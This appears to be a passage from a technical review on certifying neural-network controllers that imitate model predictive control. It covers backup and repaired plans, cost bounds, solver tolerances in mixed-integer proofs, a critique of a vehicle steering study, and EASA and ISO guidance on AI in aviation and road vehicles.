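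With the strict test, the controller used the backup in 64.3% of steps for a vehicle avoiding obstacles and 95.6% for a robot arm. The allowance cut these shares to 1.7% and 2.9%. All these figures are for networks trained by Clement and colleagues, so they don't show how often Hose and colleagues' own networks needed the backup.

In the main experiments, Clement and colleagues ran 3,000 episodes for each trained network. The cost columns give the average cost above that of the MPC. For the last two columns, they deliberately started from a poor plan, computed with the penalty on control effort multiplied by 100.

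| Plant | States | Steps that used the backup | Extra cost, network and backup | Extra cost, backup alone | Poor first plan: network and backup | Poor first plan: backup alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 10 | 0.9% | 0.10% | 1.59% | 0.85% | 11.2% |
| Chain of masses | 9 | 1.3% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.88% | 70.6% |
| Vehicle | 4 | 1.7% | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.10% | 18.0% |
| Robot arm | 14 | 2.8% | 0.26% | 0.00% | 5.3% | 71.3% |

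The network adds little when the first plan is good, and on the robot arm it slightly increases the cost. The simulated plants followed the model exactly, so repeating the MPC's first plan was already close to optimal. The network helps much more when the first plan is poor.

The networks violated a constraint in 0.6% to 7.0% of episodes without the filter and in none with it. Each decision took 0.32 to 0.46 milliseconds on average, including the simulation of the plan, compared with 12 to 35 milliseconds for the MPC solver.

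Training took 0.2 to 1.7 hours on a graphics processor, compared with the 36 to 37 hours that Hose and colleagues reported for each of their examples. Clement and colleagues trained the network directly on the predicted cost and constraint violations instead of on MPC solutions. They still ran the MPC solver on 130,000 sampled states to find which had a feasible plan.

The proof also requires a valid terminal set and terminal cost. Clement and colleagues established these for the vehicle and the robot arm. For the quadcopter and the chain of masses, they checked the conditions only on dense samples, so the guarantee for these two plants depends on the conditions also holding at points they did not sample.

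### Repairing a plan and bounding its cost

Wang and colleagues repair the network's plan instead of replacing it with a backup. They linearize the plant around the plan, solve a convex problem to find the nearest plan that satisfies the constraints of the linearized plant, and repeat. They prove that the procedure converges to a feasible plan if it starts close enough to one and the active constraints are independent.

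For a plant with two connected water tanks, the network's plans were feasible at 38.56% of 6,372 states, and at 99.92% after at most ten corrections. The average time was 1.3 milliseconds, compared with 140 milliseconds for the MPC solver. These were the network's training states, so the feasibility rate may be lower at new ones. The remaining 0.08% need some other response, such as a backup plan.

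A feasible plan keeps the plant within its limits, but convergence also depends on the plan's cost. Suppose that at distance ‖x‖ from the target, the plan costs at most r‖x‖² + d more than the optimal one. Suppose also that the stage cost is at least q‖x‖², with q > r, and that the optimal cost V is at most b‖x‖². The shifted-plan argument then gives

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − (q − r)/b)·V(x) + d.

The optimal cost therefore falls until it is close to bd/(q − r) or below, provided the calculation starts from a sublevel set at least this large. For the small plant with N = 2 and starting states up to |x| = 1.5, q is 1 and b is 4.84. If r = 0.5 and d = 0.01, the final cost is at most 0.097, and the state ends within about 0.16 of the target. Convergence to a small region around the target is called practical stability. If d is zero, the state converges to the target itself.

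To find a valid d, Wang and colleagues need a lower bound on the optimal cost and an upper bound on the cost of the corrected plan. They obtain a proven lower bound by replacing the nonlinear plant equations with convex constraints that still allow every true trajectory, then tighten it with branch and bound.

The upper bound is only statistical. For each piece of the state space, Wang and colleagues fit a plane above the plan's cost at 165 sampled states. With 99% confidence, the plane bounds the cost for at least 95% of the states in that piece. They state that this does not by itself establish stability, because the theorem needs a bound at every state. The confidence also applies to each piece separately, so with 100 pieces, the probability that all these statements hold could be as low as 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A guaranteed upper bound would remove both limitations, but it would have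 to cover the repeated corrections as well as the network.

### Which approach suits which plant

| Approach | What it guarantees | Offline work | Online work | Nonlinear plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense training data | limits and stability, if the Lipschitz constants are valid | MPC solutions on a grid that grows exponentially with the number of states | one network evaluation | yes, unless the MPC law has large jumps |
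| Random trajectories | a success probability for starts like those tested | thousands of simulations or more | one network evaluation | yes |
| Projection | limits only | a control-invariant set | a small optimization problem | only if the set can be found |
| Backup plan | limits and convergence, if the plant follows the model | a terminal set and terminal cost | one network evaluation and one simulated plan | yes |
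| Repaired plan | practical stability, if the cost bound holds at every state | branch and bound over the state space | one network evaluation and several convex problems | yes, tested with two states |

The backup plan is the most attractive option for a nonlinear plant whose processor can simulate a full plan at every step. It has worked in simulations of plants with up to 14 states, and retraining the network does not affect the proof. Disturbances still require a robust version, and the engineer also has to verify the filter's code.

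If the processor is only fast enough to evaluate the network, dense training data can provide a deterministic bound for systems with up to about four states, as long as the engineer can justify the Lipschitz constants. For larger nonlinear plants, random testing may be the only practical choice. For a linear plant with a small ReLU network, an exact mixed-integer check is usually better than dense data because it bounds the actual error and doesn't need millions of MPC solutions.

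## Checking what a certificate covers in a safety-critical system

The person approving a network controller for a real machine usually receives a solver log, a set of weights and a claim such as "stable for all permitted states". Restating the claim as a full sentence that names the property, the set of states, the plant equation and the network reveals many gaps.

### The property and its set of states

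"Stable" may mean that the state converges to the target, that it ends up near the target, or only that it stays within limits, so anyone claiming stability should specify which. Some hazards involve quantities that are not in the model, such as motor temperature, and no proof about the model covers those hazards.

The reviewer should convert the certified set to physical units and compare it with the plant's actual starting states. Networks often take inputs scaled to a range such as −1 to 1, so a box that looks large in scaled units may be small in volts or metres.

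The set that a certificate covers must also be invariant. For the plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u, an error bound of 0.05 on |x| ≤ 1.95 doesn't prove that the loop is safe when it starts at x = 1.95, because the state can move to 1.975, where the bound no longer applies.

### The plant in the proof and the real plant

The real plant deviates from its equation in several ways, and the deviations add up. With the full input of −1, the small plant stays within |x| ≤ 1.5 as long as the total deviation per step is at most 1 − 0.5 · 1.5 = 0.25. The table shows one way an engineer could divide this allowance.

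| Source of deviation | Assumed size | Effect at a state of 1.5 | Effect near the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network error | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Growth factor between 1.47 and 1.53 | 0.03 times the state | 0.045 | almost 0 |
| Outside disturbance | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Actuator error | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Error in the measured state | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 0.155 | 0.16 |

The total at the edge is below 0.25, so the interval is still invariant. The largest interval these figures allow is |x| ≤ 1.67, compared with 1.9 for the network error alone. The state ends up within about 0.34 of the target instead of 0.1.

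Measurement error doesn't change the MPC's input at the edge, because the MPC applies its full input there. But the network responds to the measured state, which can be 1.55 when the true state is 1.5, so the bound on the network's error must hold up to 1.55. In general, a measurement error of size ε changes the network's output by at most ε times the network's Lipschitz constant.

Delay is harder to treat as a small disturbance. Suppose each input reaches the small plant one step late. Near the origin, the MPC law then gives x(k+1) = 1.5x(k) − x(k−1), whose solutions oscillate without shrinking. The two-neuron network, which clips −1.5x and normally reaches the origin in one step, does worse. If the last two measured states were both 0.1, the state swings to −1.43 at the 18th step and to +1.43 at the 23rd. The remedy is to add the delayed input to the plant's state and repeat the design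 and the proof for this larger plant.

A discrete-time proof covers only the sampling instants. The state of Karg and Lucia's oscillator rotates by one radian per step. If the input is zero and the first coordinate is 5 at two successive samples, that coordinate reaches 5/cos(0.5) = 5.70 between them, above the limit of 5. For a linear plant with a constant input between samples, the state at any intermediate time is still a linear function of the last sampled state and the input. The engineer can therefore check several intermediate times with the same mixed-integer program and use a bound on how fast the state moves to cover the gaps between them.

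### The network on the device

Engineers often round a network's weights to fewer digits so that it fits on a small processor, but even slight rounding can invalidate a proof. For example, two neurons reproduce the small plant's MPC law, u = 1 − max(0, x + 1) + max(0, x − 1). If rounding changes the first neuron's weight from −1 to −0.98, the network returns −0.942 at x = 1.9. The next state is 1.908, so the interval |x| ≤ 1.9 is no longer invariant. The network also returns 0.02 at the origin, and the state settles at 0.042.

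Rounded weights are still constants, so the simplest remedy is to round them first and certify the rounded network. If the device also rounds the values that pass between layers to the nearest multiple of Δ, the program can account for this by adding a variable between −Δ/2 and Δ/2 to each neuron's output. The proof then covers every possible rounding error, but is somewhat conservative. With 32-bit arithmetic the errors are usually tiny, but the margin should still account for them.

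The reviewer should also compare everything around the network:

- The file on the device should have the same checksum as the file from which the engineer built the program.
- The proof has to include input scaling, output clipping and any filter, in the order in which the device applies them.
- The network in the proof must have the same inputs as the deployed one. An input that carries memory, such as the previous control action, adds a state to the closed loop.

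Comparing the outputs of both versions at many states is a good test for mistakes in this list, but it proves nothing about untested states.

### Outside the certified set

A fault or an unusual initial state will eventually put the plant outside the certified set. The device needs a test that detects this and a response that works from there, such as a shutdown or a stored backup plan.

The test has to allow for measurement error. If the certified set is |x| ≤ 1.9 and the measurement can be off by 0.05, the device should react at a measured value of 1.85. It must also react early enough for the response to work. In the small plant, the exact MPC law can still bring the state back from between 1.9 and 2, but no permitted input can do so above 2. A backup that takes over only when the plant reaches its limit is useless there. The backup needs its own proof, or at least a safe physical state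 that it can reliably reach.

### Numerical soundness

A solver treats a 0-1 variable as an integer if its value is within a small distance of 0 or 1, called the integrality tolerance. A tolerance of 10⁻⁵ is common, but users can change it, so a certificate should include the value from the solver's log and the solver's version.

With a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ and a big-M constant of 10⁴, a neuron that should be off can output 10⁻⁵ · 10⁴ = 0.1, which would use up an error budget of 0.1. In the two-neuron network, this error changes the control input at x = 1.9 from −1 to −0.9. The solver would then report a next state of 1.95 instead of 1.85, and the test for invariance of |x| ≤ 1.9 would fail. With the correct constant of 4, the error is 0.00004.

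On its own, this tolerance can make the computed maximum too high but never too low. The engineer can detect the resulting false alarms by running the network at the reported state.

Other rounding errors can make the proven bound too low, which is dangerous. A solver stops working on a linear program when no variable can still raise the objective at a rate above another tolerance, often 10⁻⁶. A variable with a range of 10⁴ could then raise the objective by a further 0.01, and 60 such variables could raise it by 0.6. The error is usually much smaller, but a certificate has to hold in the worst case. If the 60 variables each had a range of 4, they could raise the objective by at most 0.00024.

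Smaller constants therefore reduce both kinds of error. Bound tightening can supply them, but Schwan and colleagues note that this may be impossible if the set of states is unbounded. The reviewer should ask how the engineer obtained each constant, and be suspicious of round numbers such as 10,000. A constant that is wrong in the other direction can make the result meaningless. If someone swaps the lower and upper constants of the first neuron in the running example, the program has no solution for any state, so the solver finds no violation of any property, even a false one.

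Another remedy is to add a safety margin to the result. If the budget is 0.1, the engineer could require a proven bound of 0.099 and show that the tolerances cannot add up to more than 0.001. As with a run that stops early, the engineer must use the solver's proven bound. Tightening the tolerances also helps, but the solver may take longer, and the tolerances cannot be finer than the precision of its arithmetic.

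The most reliable remedy is to check the result again in exact arithmetic, which doesn't require repeating the search. Each branch that the solver discards is a linear program: maximize cᵀy subject to Gy ≤ h, with a known range for every entry of y. For any multipliers λ ≥ 0,

cᵀy ≤ λᵀh + (c − Gᵀλ)ᵀy.

The largest value of the last term over the ranges is easy to compute, one entry at a time. The inequality holds for every nonnegative λ, so rounding errors in the solver's multipliers do not matter. A short program can convert the multipliers to fractions and compute a bound that is certainly valid.

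In the earlier proof that the two-neuron network never overshoots from the left, one branch combined x⁺ = 1.5x + 1 − z₂ with z₂ ≥ 1 + 1.5x. The exact multiplier is 1, which gives x⁺ ≤ 0. If the solver returns 0.999999, the remainder is 0.000001 · (1.5x + 1 − z₂), which is at most 0.000001 for −2 ≤ x ≤ 0, so the checked bound is 0.000001 instead of 0. The checker must also confirm that the branches together cover every on-off assignment, so it needs a record of the search tree. If the solver cannot export one, the engineer can write a simple branch-and-bound search for a small network, or list the network's linear regions and check their corners with fractions.

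### A network that steers a small vehicle

In *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained networks to imitate an MPC that keeps a vehicle on a path, and reported a stability certificate for each of six networks.

The proof uses no mixed-integer program. It replaces each neuron by a sector condition, which says only that the output w lies between 0 and the pre-activation v, so that w(v − w) ≥ 0. Let V(x) = xᵀPx be a candidate Lyapunov function and let Λ be a diagonal matrix of positive weights. The certificate requires

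V(x⁺) − V(x) + 2wᵀΛ(v − w) < 0

for every combination of x and w except zero. The last term is never negative for the real network, so V must fall at every step. The left side is a quadratic expression in x and w, and the condition holds exactly when all eigenvalues of its matrix are negative. Checking this takes little time, and the method suits smooth activations such as the hyperbolic tangent that Vu and colleagues use.

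However, no network can satisfy the condition as printed. It must hold for w = 0, as if no neuron ever responded. The vehicle then gets no steering correction but must still return to the path by itself. A vehicle driving parallel to a straight path stays at the same offset. In the model, x⁺ = x for this state, so V does not fall and the largest eigenvalue cannot be negative. Vu and colleagues nevertheless report values from −0.0214 to −0.0362. They may have used a different condition or model in their computation, but the published proof does not support the certificates.

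A narrower sector could repair the argument. For pre-activations between −1 and 1, the hyperbolic tangent returns at least 76% of its input, which rules out neurons that don't respond. The proof would then hold only while the pre-activations stay in that range, so it would need an invariant set. The reported margin also means little by itself, because multiplying P and Λ by 10 multiplies the margin by 10.

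Even a correct version of this certificate would leave most of the reviewer's questions open:

| Question | Answer in the study |
|---|---|
| Property | convergence to the path, with no proof about lane boundaries or steering limits |
| Plant | a linear model with four states, for small angles and linear tyre forces |
| Speed | part of the model, but the value used in the proof is not stated |
| Curves and disturbances | left out of the proof |
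| Delay and camera error | no allowance |
| Network in the proof | takes the four states |
| Network on the vehicle | takes eight inputs |

The four states are the lateral error, the heading error and their rates of change. The deployed network receives the two errors but not their rates. It also receives four samples of the path's curvature, the speed and the previous steering angle. The previous angle gives the loop a memory that the model in the proof lacks. The proof also subtracts the network's output at zero error. A network that steers slightly to one side when the vehicle is on the path could therefore pass, although the real vehicle would settle to one side of the path.

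Speed changes the plant, so a certificate covers only the speeds included in its proof. In the model, the coefficient that damps sideways motion is inversely proportional to speed, so at 15 metres per second it is a hundredth of its value at 0.15 metres per second.

The vehicle drove on an indoor track at a nominal 0.15 metres per second and received a new steering command every 20 milliseconds, so it moved about 3 millimetres between commands. Vu and colleagues compared plain imitation with training on the extra cost of a wrong first input, J(x, û) − J*(x), which also appears in the stricter Lyapunov condition. They also combined the two with the stability margin. They then retrained each network on states it had visited, with the MPC supplying the correct inputs.

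| Controller | Lateral error, root mean square (mm) | Average extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| MPC | 41.5 | – |
| Imitation | 56.5 | 0.0216 |
| Imitation, retrained | 46.6 | 0.0097 |
| Extra cost | 55.8 | 0.0152 |
| Extra cost, retrained | 39.4 | 0.0192 |
| Combined | 43.0 | 0.0350 |
| Combined, retrained | 38.8 | 0.0165 |

Retraining reduced the lateral error in all three cases. The network with the lowest extra cost also matched the MPC's steering most closely, but it did not follow the path best. The combined network beat the MPC by 2.7 millimetres, but this difference may be due to chance, since Vu and colleagues report neither the number of runs nor the spread between them. Every controller, including the MPC, had a root-mean-square heading error of about 15 degrees, which is large for a model that assumes small angles.

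While the networks collected new training data, the MPC also served as a safety supervisor that could take over. This was a sensible precaution, and it would be useful to know how often the MPC intervened. The experiment shows that the networks can steer this vehicle slowly around this track, but it is weak evidence about stability at road speeds.

### Aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the most detailed aviation guidance on learned components. Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2). Proposed Issue 03, which EASA opened for ten weeks of comment in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems (Level 3).

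A central part of the guidance is learning assurance, the evidence that a developer has trained a model properly and that the model does what it should. It includes objectives for the stability of the learning algorithm and of the trained model, meaning that small changes in the training data or the input cause only small changes in the result. A bound on a network's Lipschitz constant would support such an objective, but it does not show that the plant converges. A Lyapunov certificate is better suited as evidence of intended behaviour.

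EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, an April 2023 study with Collins Aerospace, concluded that formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving properties of a system) can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some of the main certification objectives. Cofer (2023), presenting the work for Collins, described formal methods as a proposed "anticipated means of compliance" with these objectives. A controller's certified set has the least slack at the boundary of the intended operating conditions, and Cofer also listed the response to inputs near this boundary as a robustness question.

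The study's practical example was a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance on the ground. The network did not control an aircraft, and errors in its output did not feed back into its next input. The study recommends no particular method or tool, and says formal tools must scale better before they can handle models with many inputs. A follow-up project, whose final report EASA has published, investigated robustness, whether training data are representative, and whether performance carries over to new data.

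EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. In Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, it proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. The comment period closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that the agency had not yet published its responses and that a second proposal, for individual areas of aviation, was to follow. The specifications were therefore still a proposal, and an applicant with a mixed-integer certificate would have to agree with EASA on which objectives the certificate supports.

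### Road-vehicle guidance

For road vehicles, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800:2024, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It complements ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation.

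Under ISO/PAS 8800, a manufacturer derives safety requirements for the AI system, checks the data, verifies and validates the system, and combines the evidence in an assurance argument for the vehicle. A certificate for a steering network could support one claim in that argument, such as "the vehicle stays in its lane at speeds from 5 to 15 metres per second". The manufacturer would need separate evidence that the plant model is valid at those speeds and that the camera error stays within its assumed bound.

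ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3, a draft specification on testing AI systems, describes formal verification as a way to prove properties mathematically, especially in safety-critical applications. It gives theorem proving, model checking and symbolic analysis as examples. The draft covers AI systems in general, so a manufacturer would still have to translate a road-safety requirement into a set of states and a property that a solver can check.
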